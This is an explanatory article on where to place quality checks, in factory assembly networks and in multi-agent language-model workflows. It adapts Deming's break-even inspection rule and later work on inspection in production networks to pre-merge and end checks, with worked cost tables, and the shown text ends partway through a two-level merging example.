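# Where to check work in assembly networks and multi-agent workflows

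## What is an assembly network, and how does an agent workflow resemble one?

An assembly network is a production system that makes parts on parallel lines and then joins them into one product, possibly in several successive steps. Any part or joining step can be faulty, so whoever runs the factory has to decide whether to inspect every part before joining, only the finished product, or both. Engineers have published on this decision since at least the 1960s.

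A similar decision now comes up in software. A *language-model agent* is a program in which a large language model chooses the steps of a task (a web search, a calculation, a paragraph of text) and carries them out using tools. Some systems split a large task among several agents, run them at the same time and combine their outputs. The designer can add checks to each output before it is combined with the others, to the combined result, or to both.

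### Serial, branching and assembly systems

A desk lamp factory might have two lines that feed a final station. On one line, a worker makes the lamp's head by soldering light-emitting diodes to a circuit board and fitting the board into a shade. On the other, a worker makes the base by mounting a power supply and a switch in a weighted foot. At the final station, a third worker screws the head to the base, connects the wires and boxes the lamp. The head and base are subassemblies, and the boxed lamp is the final product.

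On its own, the head line is a *serial* system, in which every stage passes its work to one next stage. The factory as a whole is an *assembly* system, or convergent system. *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies* (Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding, 2006) defines this as a system in which each workstation has at most one successor but may have many predecessors. In a *branching* system, a workstation can have more than one successor. For example, a moulding machine would have two if it supplied plastic housings to both the desk-lamp line and a floor-lamp line.

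A *merge* is a step that combines several lines of work into one. Each line that leads into it is a *branch*, and the number of branches is its *fan-in*. The final station in the lamp factory has a fan-in of two. In a bigger product, a subassembly that comes out of one merge may feed into another.

Most of the theory deals with serial lines. Mandroli and colleagues list nearly fifty studies of serial systems and only four of assembly systems. Twelve years later, Rezaei-Malek, Mohammadi and colleagues (2018), in *A review on optimisation of part quality inspection planning*, found the same imbalance. The reason they gave is that a defect's path down a single line is easy to model, while tracing a defect to its root becomes mathematically complex once lines converge.

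### Inspection, rework, scrap and escape

*Inspection* compares an item with its specification and accepts or rejects it. What happens to a rejected item depends on the fault. Rezaei-Malek and colleagues distinguish four responses:

- *Rework* sends the item back to an earlier stage. A lamp head with a bad solder joint returns to the soldering bench.
- *Repair*, in their usage, mends the item and lets it continue as a lower grade. A base with a filled dent might sell as a second.
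- *Replacement* swaps in a good item.
- *Scrap* throws the item away, along with the material and labour in it.

Inspectors make mistakes. The *detection rate* of a check is the share of faulty items that it rejects. A *false alarm* is the rejection of a good item. An *escape* is a fault that passes every check and reaches the customer, such as a flickering lamp. Mandroli and colleagues point out that inspection models treat human and automatic inspectors alike, because a few parameters, such as the two error rates, describe either. This makes it reasonable to try the theory on agents, since a language model that checks another model's work also has a detection rate and a false-alarm rate.

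The place of a check matters because faults get more expensive to fix as more work is done. A dead power supply found in a loose base wastes only the power supply, but once the lamp is boxed, the factory must also unbox and dismantle it or throw away a good head. Inspecting only finished lamps means paying for one inspection per lamp instead of two or three, but it makes *localisation* harder, which means finding the branch or merge that caused a failure in the combined result. When a boxed lamp does not light, the cause may be in the head, the base or the wiring between them.

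### What agent workflows look like

*From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) surveys 77 works on agent workflows and describes all such workflows as graphs. The nodes are actions such as model calls, searches, code execution and validation, and the edges are the dependencies between them. A *task graph*, as used here, is narrower. Its nodes are a workflow's subtasks, its edges are the outputs passed between them, and it has no loops.

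In one common arrangement, an *orchestrator*, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, divides the task, assigns the subtasks and has the results combined. A *subagent* is a language-model agent that carries out one subtask. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the orchestrator creates subagents during the task. Each has its own role, model, tools and instructions, and several run at once.

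Suppose a city council wants a report on whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. The orchestrator sends five questions to five subagents:

1. What do the buses cost to buy?
2. What charging equipment do they need?
3. How far do they travel on a winter day?
4. How long do the batteries last?
5. What happened in cities that have already switched?

Each of the five subagents searches, reads and returns a page of findings without seeing the others' work. A sixth agent, the writer, merges the five pages into one report.

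The writer's step is a merge with a fan-in of five. From the subagents onward, this task graph is an assembly network in the sense of Mandroli and colleagues, since each subagent has exactly one successor. The orchestrator does not fit their rule because it has five successors. A mistake by the orchestrator, such as putting the wrong city in the instructions, would spoil all five branches, much as a wrong drawing would spoil both lines of the lamp factory.

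| Lamp factory | Agent workflow | Bus report |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Subtask | Finding out the winter range |
| Subassembly | Output of a subagent | A page of findings with sources |
| Assembly station | Merge | The writer's step |
| Defect | Error in an output | A range in miles with the label "km" |
| Inspection station | Verifier | Another agent that opens each source and compares the figures |
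| Rework | Retry | The same subagent answers again, with the verifier's objection in its instructions |
| Scrap and replacement | Discarded output and new attempt | A fresh subagent starts the question from nothing |
| Escape | Error that reaches the user | The wrong range in the report that the council reads |

A *verifier* is any test, program, model or person that checks an agent's output. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes several that rely on language models. A model may criticise and revise its own output, a larger model may criticise it, or a separate judge model may compare independent answers. Retries usually have a limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loop in which an evaluator scores an output and adds its criticism to the generator's instructions, until the output meets the standard or the loop reaches its retry limit.

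Agent workflows also change structure far more easily than factories do. A factory layout may stand for years, so engineers can study one station at length. Yue and colleagues distinguish workflows with a fixed structure from those whose structure the system selects, generates or edits for each request. When the structure changes between requests, a rule about where to check work has to refer to positions that recur in every graph, such as "before a merge".

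### Four ways to place the checks

Factories and agent workflows share the same basic options. In the bus example they look like this:

- **No check.** The writer merges whatever arrives, and the council gets the result.
- **Pre-merge checks.** A *pre-merge check* examines the output of one branch before the merge. Five verifiers examine five pages, and nobody examines the report.
- **End check.** An *end check* examines the final combined result. One verifier reads the finished report.
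- **Both.** Six checks in all.

With two merges in a row, an end check still means a check of the final result only, and pre-merge checks can happen before either merge.

Rezaei-Malek and colleagues describe inspecting after every stage and inspecting only at the end as two distinct strategies, each with a drawback that the other avoids. Ro and colleagues describe a similar tradeoff for agents, where checking only the last node misses the chance to stop errors early, while checking every node adds too much delay and expense. Which policy costs least depends on the error rates, the price of a check and the price of discovering an error late. The verifier's quality also matters. In the works that Yue and colleagues surveyed, verifiers helped most when they were inexpensive to run and tested something relevant to the final result, as unit tests do for code.

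### Parts of one answer and rival answers

The bus report needs all five pages. If the purchase price is wrong, four good pages on other subjects do not correct it. But an orchestrator could instead give all five subagents the same question, such as the winter range, and keep the answer that most of them return. A single wrong answer can then be outvoted. Both workflows have the same task graph, with five branches and one merge, but errors pass through them differently.

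*Sage-A1.5* (2026), which describes an agent model built at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, puts the distinction in logical notation. When subagents supply complementary parts, the result has the form A ∧ B ∧ C, meaning all three must hold. The paper's example is a system design whose data, interface and deployment components have to fit together. When subagents try different approaches to one question, the form is A ∨ B ∨ C, and one good candidate can be enough. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) presents a workflow built entirely on the "and" form, in which a parent task produces its result only after all its subtasks have returned theirs.

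When subagents each produce a part of the result, fan-in makes an error in the result more likely. If each of the five subagents is right nine times in ten, and their errors are independent, all five are right in 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of runs. The lamp factory has the same problem, because a good base cannot make up for a bad head. This is the case where inspection theory can help.

The usual way to combine rival answers from a language model is *self-consistency*, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as putting the same query to a model several times and taking the majority answer. Assembly networks have no counterpart to this, since a factory doesn't build five heads for one lamp and keep the most common kind. With five answers, two can be wrong and the majority will still be right, so the merge partly serves as a check, though a weaker one when the branches share their mistakes.

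The "or" notation slightly overstates how easily such merges succeed. One correct candidate is enough only if whoever chooses can recognise it, and a vote needs more than one. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes cases where at least one parallel attempt had found the correct answer and the aggregating agent still failed. On two of the four test sets, with 19 and 45 annotated failures, the most common cause was that the agent had retrieved the right evidence and then misread or ignored it.

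Real workflows mix the two forms. For example, three subagents might vote on the winter range, and the winning figure would then go to the writer as one of five parts.

### Where the correspondence is loose

Mandroli and colleagues report that inspection research commonly assumes that quality is either good or bad, with nothing between, and that customers judge it perfectly. The first assumption fits a lamp, which either lights or does not, but agent errors are graded. For example, a page on battery life may cite a sound source and give the right figure for an older model of bus, yet reach a misleading conclusion. The verifier therefore needs a threshold, and a stricter one misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms. The same problem arises in factories with measured dimensions, where somebody has to set the tolerance, so the difference here is one of degree. The assumption about customers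 fits agent work less well. A buyer notices a lamp that does not light, but a councillor may never notice a wrong range, in which case there is no complaint to learn from.

Retries are another weak point in the analogy. Some inspection models give a reworked item the same probability of failing as at first processing. An agent that has failed a question once may be more likely to fail on the retry, because the first failure suggests that the question is hard for it. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, drew independent answers from two small open models. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, 47% of the wrong answers repeated an earlier wrong answer to the same problem. On a set of short programming tasks, 77% to 78% of the failures reproduced exactly the failing test output of an earlier attempt. When the models were shown their previous wrong answer,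 they repeated it 62.8% of the time without feedback and 35.9% of the time with feedback, on average over three test sets. A retry that includes the verifier's objection is therefore closer to real rework than a second run without it. The problem may also occur in larger models. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) reports that wrong answers became more concentrated on a single alternative as models grew.

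Assembling a product does not repair a faulty diode in it, but an agent that merges other agents' work can sometimes make up for a faulty input. In one example from *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026), three agents tried to find out what a character says in a video. One failed to get the transcript, another found the quotation through a web search, and the agent that combined their attempts set the failure aside and answered correctly.

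Agents that merge inputs also lose information that arrived intact. *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) describes a software team of three agents. One passes on the name of a verified software image, another names a different image, and the third writes a valid configuration file that omits the verified image. In tests across 900 tasks and four fairly small models, agents with several inputs tended to drop a requirement that only a minority of the branches carried, a loss that cannot arise in a simple chain. Gao and colleagues used a language model to grade orchestrators on how they divided tasks, delegated them and combined the results, and the orchestrators scored lowest on combining. The bus report can therefore be wrong even when all five pages are correct, and can occasionally be correct despite a wrong page.

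## When does it pay to check the parts before combining them?

Checking parts before combining them is worthwhile when the average damage it prevents outweighs the resources it uses. This is simple to calculate when only one part is in doubt. With several, the damage is harder to estimate because it depends on how much good work a failure wastes and whether anyone can tell which part was at fault.

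### A break-even rule for one part

The usual starting point is a rule that Deming (1989), in *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, worked out for parts that a factory buys from a supplier. W. Edwards Deming was an American statistician whose teaching shaped quality control in Japanese industry. He made four assumptions:

- Only one part of the product is in doubt.
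- The factory tests every finished product before it leaves.
- A faulty part always makes the product fail that test, and a good part never does.
- The supplier provides spare parts to replace faulty ones.

Let p be the share of parts that are faulty and k₁ the cost of inspecting one part. Let k₂ be the cost of dismantling, repairing, reassembling and retesting a product that failed because of the part, and k the average cost of finding a good replacement.

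A factory that inspects every part pays k₁ each time, plus k whenever the part is faulty, which comes to k₁ + pk. A factory that inspects none pays p(k₂ + k). The replacement cost pk appears in both sums and cancels, so the choice depends only on whether k₁ is smaller than pk₂. Inspection is cheaper when

p > k₁/k₂

Suppose testing a lamp's power supply costs 40 cents, and unboxing a dead lamp, swapping the power supply and repacking the lamp costs $20. Testing breaks even when 0.40/20, or 2%, of power supplies are dead. If 3% are dead, the test costs 40 cents per lamp and saves 60 cents on average.

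In one of Deming's cases, a television manufacturer tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each, and found one or two bad ones in ten thousand. Replacing a bad circuit at the end of the line cost a hundred times as much as the test, so the break-even defect rate was 1%, far above the actual rate of about 0.015%. The tests cost 29.6 cents more per circuit than they saved. With 60 circuits in a set, the manufacturer lost $17.76 per television, almost a tenth of the production cost.

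At a New York bank, by contrast, reviewing every transaction was cheaper than reviewing none. Each review cost 25 cents and correcting an error further down the line cost $500 on average, so the break-even rate was one error in 2,000 transactions. The bank's staff made at least one in 1,000. Deming added that a reviewer in this kind of work may find only half of the errors, or two thirds at best. If reviewers found half of the errors and staff made one in 1,000, each review would save exactly the 25 cents it cost.

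Testing and not testing cost about the same when the defect rate is close to break-even. In another of Deming's examples, a car maker tested engines for $20 each, a bad engine cost an extra $960 if it reached the drivetrain, and 2% were bad. The break-even rate was 1 in 48, or 2.1%, so dropping the test would have saved 80 cents per engine. Deming preferred to keep inspecting in such cases because it provides information about the parts.

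If nobody can repair the failed product, k₂ becomes the value the factory loses by scrapping or downgrading it. The break-even rate then rises slightly, to k₁/[k₂(1 − p)], because the factory now pays to find a replacement only when it inspects. For one manufacturer of coated rods, inspecting a bare rod cost 7 cents, a spoiled finished rod cost $15, and 1% of bare rods were faulty. Inspecting every rod cost 7.07 cents per good rod, compared with 15 cents for inspecting none.

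### Why inspecting a sample can be a bad compromise

Under Deming's assumptions, a factory should inspect either every part or no part. Suppose it inspects a fraction f of them, chosen at random. Apart from the small cost of replacements, it pays an average of fk₁ per part for inspection and (1 − f)pk₂ per part for the faults it lets through. The total is linear in f, so it is lowest at f = 0 or f = 1.

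A hard disk maker was examining too few of its aluminium blanks. It examined 65 from each delivery of 1,000 and rejected the delivery if five or more were faulty, which almost never happened. About 2.5% of the blanks had visible faults. Examining a blank cost 7 cents, and a faulty one wasted $11 of work on the finished disk. Deming calculated that the sampling plan cost 39 cents per blank, while examining every blank would have cost 20 cents, even though handling during the examination ruined one blank in a hundred.

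If each part has the same chance of being faulty, independently of the others, the number of faults in a sample gives no information about the rest of that delivery, so sampling can't identify which deliveries are bad. Deming compared choosing deliveries by such samples to tossing coins. The sample does help to estimate the supplier's long-run fault rate, which the factory needs to know before it can apply the rule.

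### Several parts in one product

For a product with several parts, Deming applied the same test to each part separately. Let kᵢ be the cost of inspecting part i, pᵢ its fault rate, and K the extra cost when the finished product fails. The factory inspects part i if

pᵢ > kᵢ/K

Suppose a failed lamp costs $20 to fix, testing a head costs 30 cents, and testing a base costs 40 cents. The break-even fault rates are 1.5% for heads and 2% for bases. If 1% of heads and 3% of bases are faulty, the factory should test only the bases.

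This version of the rule approximates the probability that the product fails as the sum of the parts' fault rates, which is accurate only when the rates are small. For two parts with fault rates of 5% each, the sum is 10% and the true probability is 9.75%. For five parts with fault rates of 10% each, the sum is 50% and the true probability is 41%.

Even tiny fault rates add up when there are many parts. In one of Deming's examples, the boot of a car has 70 welded joints and a welder makes one bad joint in 2,100. One boot in 30 then leaks, and somebody has to find and repair the leak.

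The rule also assumes that K is the same whichever part is faulty. Deming pointed out that a failed product costs more to correct when it has more parts, because it is harder to tell which one failed. A technician can easily blame the wrong part, and two parts may have failed at once. K therefore includes the cost of locating the fault, which the formula does not show separately.

He also noted that the cost of a defect can rise perhaps tenfold with each stage of work before it is found, so testing subassemblies along the way can avoid the highest costs. Choosing where to put these tests in a network with several merges is a separate problem.

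### When all-or-none fails

Statisticians have criticised Deming's treatment of sampling. How much of the criticism applies depends on two conditions behind his all-or-none result, which says it is cheapest to inspect either every item or none. Each item's quality must be independent of the others', with the same chance of a fault, and the total cost must be the sum of a separate cost for each item. Under these conditions, the result is more general than Deming's derivation suggests. It holds even if the inspector decides after each item whether to continue, and even if inspectors make mistakes, as long as those mistakes are also independent. If either condition fails, inspecting only some of the items can be cheapest.

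For the first condition, suppose that inspecting a part costs $1 and a fault found late costs $10, so the break-even fault rate is 10%. Half of the deliveries contain 1% faulty parts and the other half 30%. Ignoring replacements, inspecting nothing costs an average of $1.55 per part, and inspecting everything costs $1. A buyer who could tell the deliveries apart would inspect only the bad ones, for an average of 55 cents per part. A sample of 30 parts almost always distinguishes them, because it contains about nine faulty parts if the delivery is bad and usually none if it is good. In a delivery of 1,000 parts, the sample costs $30, or 3 cents per part.

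Deming had allowed for this. When quality swings unpredictably from one side of the break-even rate to the other, which he called a state of chaos, he recommended either inspecting everything or following a scheme by the statistician Joyce Orsini. In her scheme, the buyer inspects everything if k₂ is at least 1,000 times k₁, and nothing if it is less than ten times k₁. In between, the buyer tests 200 parts from each delivery and inspects the rest only if any of the 200 is faulty. Deming regarded this as a stopgap until the supplier's process became stable. The objection therefore applies to unstable processes, whereas he was defending all-or-none inspection for stable ones.

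An operator of agents may well be in the unstable position. A subagent's overall error rate can be steady over thousands of questions but much higher on hard questions than on easy ones. If the orchestrator can identify the hard questions in advance, it can apply the break-even rule separately to hard and easy questions.

The second condition is hard for any assembly to meet. A failed bus report wastes the same merge whether one page is wrong or three, so the costs can't be divided neatly among the pages. Calculating the cost of the whole workflow helps show the effect.

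### The cost of one good report

Let the costs of the bus report be in cents, though only their proportions matter:

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of branches | n | 5 |
| Work on one page | w | 10 |
| Probability that a page is wrong | p | 0.1 or 0.01 |
| Pre-merge check of one page | c | 2 |
| Merge | m | 5 or 50 |
| Probability that a merge goes wrong | r | 0.05 |
| End check | e | 4 |

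Suppose that every check catches every error and raises no false alarms. Suppose also that errors are independent and that a second attempt at a page is as likely to be wrong as the first. This last assumption makes retries look more effective than they are, since Chen and colleagues found that models often repeat their own wrong answers. Shared errors and unreliable verifiers need a separate model. Because the end check catches every error, the three policies below all deliver correct reports and differ only in how much work each report takes. The worked figures use p = 0.1 and m = 5.

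**Policy A: an end check only.** When a report fails, the orchestrator does not know why, so it discards everything and starts again. One round costs 50 for the pages, 5 for the merge and 4 for the end check, or 59 in all. All five pages and the merge are right with probability 0.9⁵ × 0.95 ≈ 0.56, so a good report takes 1.8 rounds on average:

A = (nw + m + e) / [(1 − p)ⁿ(1 − r)] ≈ 105

**Policy B: pre-merge checks and an end check.** A verifier examines each page, and a subagent rewrites any faulty page until it passes. A good page costs 12/0.9 ≈ 13.3. The writer receives only good pages, so a failed end check must mean that the merge went wrong. The writer then merges the same pages again:

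B = n(w + c)/(1 − p) + (m + e)/(1 − r) ≈ 76

**Policy C: an end check that traces faults.** There are no pre-merge checks, but when a report fails, the end check names every faulty page and any fault in the merge, at no extra charge. The subagents rewrite only the faulty pages, and the writer merges again. Each page then costs 10/0.9 ≈ 11.1 by the time it is right, and every round adds a merge and an end check:

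C = nw/(1 − p) + (m + e)R ≈ 69

Here R is the expected number of rounds. After k attempts, a given page is still wrong with probability pᵏ, so at least one of the n pages is still wrong with probability 1 − (1 − pᵏ)ⁿ. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of rounds that bad pages spoil. Once the pages are right, the merge needs 1/(1 − r) attempts on average. Together,

R = 1/(1 − r) + Σ [1 − (1 − pᵏ)ⁿ], summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

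With five branches and p = 0.1, bad pages spoil 0.46 rounds on average and R is 1.52.

The same formulas give the costs for rarer errors and for a more expensive merge:

| Page error p | Merge cost m | A: end check only | B: pre-merge checks and end check | C: end check that traces faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 105 | 76 | 69 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 65 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 185 | 124 | 137 |

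When one page in ten is wrong, checking pages before the merge saves 29 per report with the cheap merge and 62 with the expensive one. When one page in a hundred is wrong, the checks add 5 per report, because all five pages are already right 95% of the time.

Dropping the end check from policy B would also save about 4.5 per report in the first row, but 5% of reports would then be wrong. Dividing that saving by 5% gives a break-even cost of about 89 per wrong report. If a wrong report costs the council more than that, the end check is worth keeping.

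### What pre-merge checks save

Pre-merge checks save money in two ways. They stop the writer from merging bad pages, and they show which pages are bad, so the orchestrator doesn't have to replace the good ones too. Comparing policies B and C measures only the saving from avoided merges, because both policies redo only faulty work.

In the first row of the table, the pre-merge checks cost 10/0.9 ≈ 11.1 per good report, including the checks of rewritten pages. They avoid 0.46 rounds of merging and end checking, which saves about 4.2 at 9 per round. If the end check already locates the bad pages at no extra cost, adding the pre-merge checks therefore raises the total cost by 6.9. If the merge costs 50, avoiding the same 0.46 rounds saves 25, and the checks lower the total cost by 14. The two policies cost the same when the merge costs about 20, twice as much as a page.

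Localisation alone accounts for the difference between A and C. It is worth 36 per good report in the first row, 5 in the second and 48 in the third. In the first row, almost all of the advantage of pre-merge checks over a plain end check comes from showing which pages are bad.

Deming's ratio gives a quick estimate of the error rate at which the checks become worthwhile. Under policy A, a bad page wastes four other pages, a merge and an end check, which together cost 49. A check costs 2, so the break-even rate should be about 2/49, or 4%. The full formulas give a lower rate, 2.7%, mainly because policy B also keeps the five pages when the merge goes wrong, while policy A throws them away.

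If the end check can trace faults without extra work, a bad page wastes only a merge and an end check, and Deming's ratio rises to 2/9, or 22%. The full formulas give a higher break-even rate, about 36%, because one failed merge can expose several bad pages, while Deming's ratio counts a wasted merge for each. With the same check and the same merge, the error rate that justifies pre-merge checks can be 2.7% or about 36%, depending on how easily the orchestrator can trace a failure.

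### What localisation is worth

Tracing a failure usually takes work, because a person or agent has to compare the faulty report with its five pages and may need to reopen the sources. If tracing costs L for each failed round, policy C costs an extra L(R − 1). The first row of the table has 0.52 failed rounds per good report, so policy C's advantage of 6.9 over pre-merge checks disappears when L reaches about 13, a little more than the cost of writing a page. How well people and agents can trace failures in practice is an empirical question.

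Tracing is worth far more when the alternative is policy A, in which the orchestrator starts again from nothing. In the first row, it is worth spending up to 70 per failed round on a diagnosis. That is more than the 59 that a complete new round costs, because a new round can also introduce errors into pages that were right. In the second row, where errors are rare, the limit is about 48.

The orchestrator can also skip the page checks at first and run them only if the end check fails, to trace the failure. If all five pages pass, the merge caused the failure. Checking five pages costs 10, which is less than 13, so postponing the checks is cheaper than running them on every report. In the first row, a good report then costs at most 74, against 76 with pre-merge checks. In the second row, it costs at most 61, less than either A or B. In the third row, postponing the checks does not help, because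 each bad page has already wasted a merge that cost 50. This approach relies on the end check catching every bad page, even after the writer has shortened and rephrased it.

### Checking only some of the branches

An orchestrator can also check some pages and leave the others. Suppose it keeps the pages that have passed a check, and after a failed end check replaces all the unchecked ones and repeats the merge. With p = 0.1 and m = 5, the cost of a good report depends on the number of pages checked as follows:

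| Pages checked before the merge | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per good report | 105.2 | 91.9 | 83.0 | 77.7 | 75.6 | 76.1 |

Checking four of the five pages costs the least. The first check saves 13, the fourth saves 2, and the fifth costs more than it saves. Once four pages have passed, a failed end check means the error is in the unchecked page or the merge. Redoing both when that happens costs slightly less than checking the last page every time.

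The errors here are independent and equally likely, so the first condition for all-or-none holds. The second fails because the value of a check depends on how many other pages the orchestrator has checked. Checking four pages is cheaper than checking five by less than one cent, but checking five is cheaper when the merge is expensive. With m = 50, the cost is 128 with four checks and 124 with five. In a real workflow, where pages differ, the natural page to skip is the one with the lowest error rate or the most expensive check.

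### What happens with more branches

The gap between A and B widens quickly as the number of branches grows. The following costs again assume p = 0.1 and m = 5:

| Branches | A: end check only | B: pre-merge checks and end check | C: end check that traces faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 23 | 22 |
| 2 | 38 | 36 | 34 |
| 5 | 105 | 76 | 69 |
| 10 | 329 | 143 | 127 |
| 20 | 1,810 | 276 | 241 |

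Under policy A, each additional branch multiplies the chance of a clean round by 0.9 and adds a page to what the orchestrator discards after a failure. With 20 branches, only about one round in nine succeeds. Under policy B, a bad page affects only itself, so each branch adds the same 13.3 to the cost.

Policy C also avoids the steep rise, because the subagents rewrite all the faulty pages in the same round. The expected number of rounds grows only from 1.5 with five branches to 2.1 with twenty. However, the assumption of free tracing is less realistic with twenty branches, because an investigator has twenty pages to consider instead of five.

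When many branches merge, checking them first can be worthwhile even if errors are rare. With p = 0.01 and m = 5, policy B costs less than a plain end check only when there are at least 14 branches.

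## Where do the best inspection points lie in a network with several merges?

In a network with several merges, the value of a check at one point depends on the checks at other points. A check just after a merge can catch errors from every branch that feeds it, so the cheapest plan often puts checks there and none on the branches. Finding that plan is easy if each error has its own repair cost. Finding it can be much harder if one error wastes the work of many branches.

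### All or nothing at each point

Britney (1972), in *Optimal Screening Plans for Nonserial Production Systems*, analysed production networks that need not form a single line. Each inspection station can examine any share of the items that pass it, from none to all. The aim is to minimise the expected total cost of inspections, repairs and defects that reach the customer.

To calculate this total, Britney used absorbing Markov chains to work out where each fault ends up. A *Markov chain* describes something that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An *absorbing* state is one it never leaves. For a fault in a factory, the ordinary states can be the production stages, and the absorbing states can be being found at a particular station and reaching the customer.

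Suppose the lamp factory tests a random 60% of heads and a random half of the finished lamps. The head test finds 60% of the faulty heads, the final test finds 20%, and the other 20% reach customers. Multiplying each share by its cost and adding the results gives the expected cost of a faulty head. If items can take several routes or return for rework, matrix algebra gives the shares. Let Q hold the probabilities of moving between ordinary states, and R the probabilities of moving from ordinary states to final (absorbing) ones. Then (I − Q)⁻¹R gives the probability of each final outcome from each starting state.

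Britney showed that if the total cost is *quasi-concave*, the cheapest plan inspects either everything or nothing at each station. A cost is quasi-concave if no plan on the straight line between two others costs less than the cheaper of those two. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Take a plan in which some station inspects only a fraction of the items, such as 60%.
2. Leave every other station as it is, and consider two alternatives, in which this station inspects nothing or everything. The original plan lies on the straight line between them.
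3. Because the cost is quasi-concave, at least one alternative costs no more than the original. Switch to it.
4. Do the same for every other station that inspects a fraction. No switch raises the cost, and in the end every station inspects everything or nothing.

The lamp factory shows why costs often behave this way. Let f be the share of heads tested and g the share of finished lamps tested, and let the tests cost t₁ and t₂. A share p of heads are faulty. A faulty head costs h₁ if the head test finds it, h₂ if the final test finds it and h₃ if it reaches a customer. The average cost per lamp is

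ft₁ + gt₂ + p[fh₁ + (1 − f)gh₂ + (1 − f)(1 − g)h₃]

This is linear in each of f and g when the other is held fixed, so Deming's argument against inspecting a sample applies to each station in turn.

However, the slope of the line in f depends on g, because testing heads saves less when the final test catches many of the faults anyway. The factory therefore has to compare whole plans. With n stations there are 2ⁿ all-or-nothing plans, and Britney searched them by *branch and bound*. This method settles the choice at one station at a time and drops a partial plan once even its cheapest completion would cost more than the best complete plan found so far.

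The result applies to each station separately, so some stations can inspect everything while others inspect nothing. When the orchestrator checks four of the bus report's five pages, it inspects everything at four points and nothing at the fifth.

### When partial inspection is cheaper

Yum and McDowell (1981), in *The Optimal Allocation of Inspection Effort*, allowed for inspectors who make mistakes, so inspecting the same items more than once may be worthwhile. They found that an optimal plan exists in which each point either skips inspection or inspects all of its items one or more times.

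Suppose an inspection finds 80% of the faults that are present, and repeated inspections make independent mistakes. One round misses 20% of the faults and two rounds miss 4%. Inspecting everything once and a random half of it again misses 12%, and both this miss rate and the cost of inspection are halfway between those for one round and two. The total cost therefore follows a straight line between one whole number of rounds and the next, so it is lowest at a whole number. The problem becomes a set of yes-or-no decisions about whether to carry out each possible round at each point, which is called a zero-one program. It is nonlinear because a fault survives only if every round misses it, so the miss rates multiply.

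The result holds only if inspection is unlimited and the factory mixes inspected and uninspected items before the next stage. Otherwise, partial inspection may be cheaper.

**Limited inspection.** Suppose testing a head saves 50 cents on average after the cost of the test, and testing a base saves 20 cents. With unlimited time, the factory should test every head and every base. If its one inspector has time for only 130 tests per 100 lamps, it should test every head and 30% of the bases. The inspector doesn't have time to test every base, but testing none would waste the time left after the heads, so step 3 of the argument no longer works. *An Optimal Plan of Zero-Defect Single-Sampling by Attributes for Incoming Inspections* covers a problem of this kind, the problem of choosing a sample size for each part that arrives at an assembly line when inspection resources are limited.

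**Separate handling.** Suppose two machines mould the same housing, and each supplies half of what an assembly station needs. The factory has already inspected the first machine's housings, so none are faulty, but 8% of the second machine's are. Inspecting a housing at the station costs $1, and assembling a faulty one costs $20, so inspection breaks even at a fault rate of 5%. If the factory mixes the housings, 4% are faulty, and it is cheapest to inspect none, at an average cost of 80 cents per housing. If it keeps them apart, it can inspect only the second machine's housings, at an average cost of 50 cents. The all-or-nothing rule still holds for each machine's output, even though the factory inspects half of the station's housings overall.

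Agent workflows can easily fail both conditions. An operator may limit the money or time available for checks, and software can record, with almost no overhead, which outputs have passed a check so that a later verifier can skip them.

Partial inspection can also be best when the first items inspected reveal the quality of the rest, as with the good and bad deliveries in the one-merge model. Mandroli and colleagues call this *dynamic inspection*. Inspectors examine a batch item by item and decide as they go whether to accept or reject it. In *Sequential inspection in a two-stage system*, Yao and Zheng studied a line with two stages whose defect rates vary randomly from batch to batch. The best policy at the first stage follows a sequence of thresholds. For example, inspectors might continue after ten items only if they have found at least one fault, and after twenty only if they have found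 at least two.

Zheng (2000) applied the same approach to an assembly system in which each product has two components. Inspectors can find and repair faulty components before assembly, and the aim is to minimise the total cost of inspection, repair and warranty claims. Zheng focused on simple threshold rules that come close to this minimum.

Joining two components can also make the value of inspecting one depend on whether the other is inspected. If the lamp factory pays one warranty claim per failed lamp, a faulty head adds nothing to the claim when the base is faulty too. With 30% of bases faulty, repairing a faulty head prevents a claim only 70% of the time. Repairing the bases therefore makes inspecting the heads more worthwhile.

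### A report with two levels of merging

Suppose the city council wants a longer report with two chapters, one on buses and one on charging. Three subagents each write a page for the first chapter, and three others do the same for the second. A chapter writer merges each set of three pages, and a final writer merges the two chapters. There are nine possible inspection points: the six pages, the two chapters and the finished report.

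| Point | New errors on average | Cost of a check | Cost of repairing an error found there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each page | 0.1 | $0.50 | $1 |
| Each chapter | 0.05 | $0.80 | $4 |
| Finished report | 0.05 | $1.20 | $12 |
| After delivery to the council | none | none | $40 |

Every check finds all the errors present and raises no false alarms. An error stays in the work until the next check downstream, where somebody repairs it at that point's repair price. If there is no further check, it reaches the council and costs $40. The repair price includes tracing the error, and the cost of each error doesn't depend on how many others there are.

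With no checks, the average report contains 0.75 errors and costs $30 in repairs. The following plans treat all pages alike and both chapters alike:

| Checks | Inspection | Repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapters and report | $2.80 | $3.40 | $6.20 |
| Chapters only | $1.60 | $4.80 | $6.40 |
| Pages and report | $4.20 | $2.40 | $6.60 |
| Every point | $5.80 | $1.60 | $7.40 |
| Pages and chapters | $4.60 | $3.00 | $7.60 |
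| Pages only | $3.00 | $6.60 | $9.60 |
| Report only | $1.20 | $9.00 | $10.20 |

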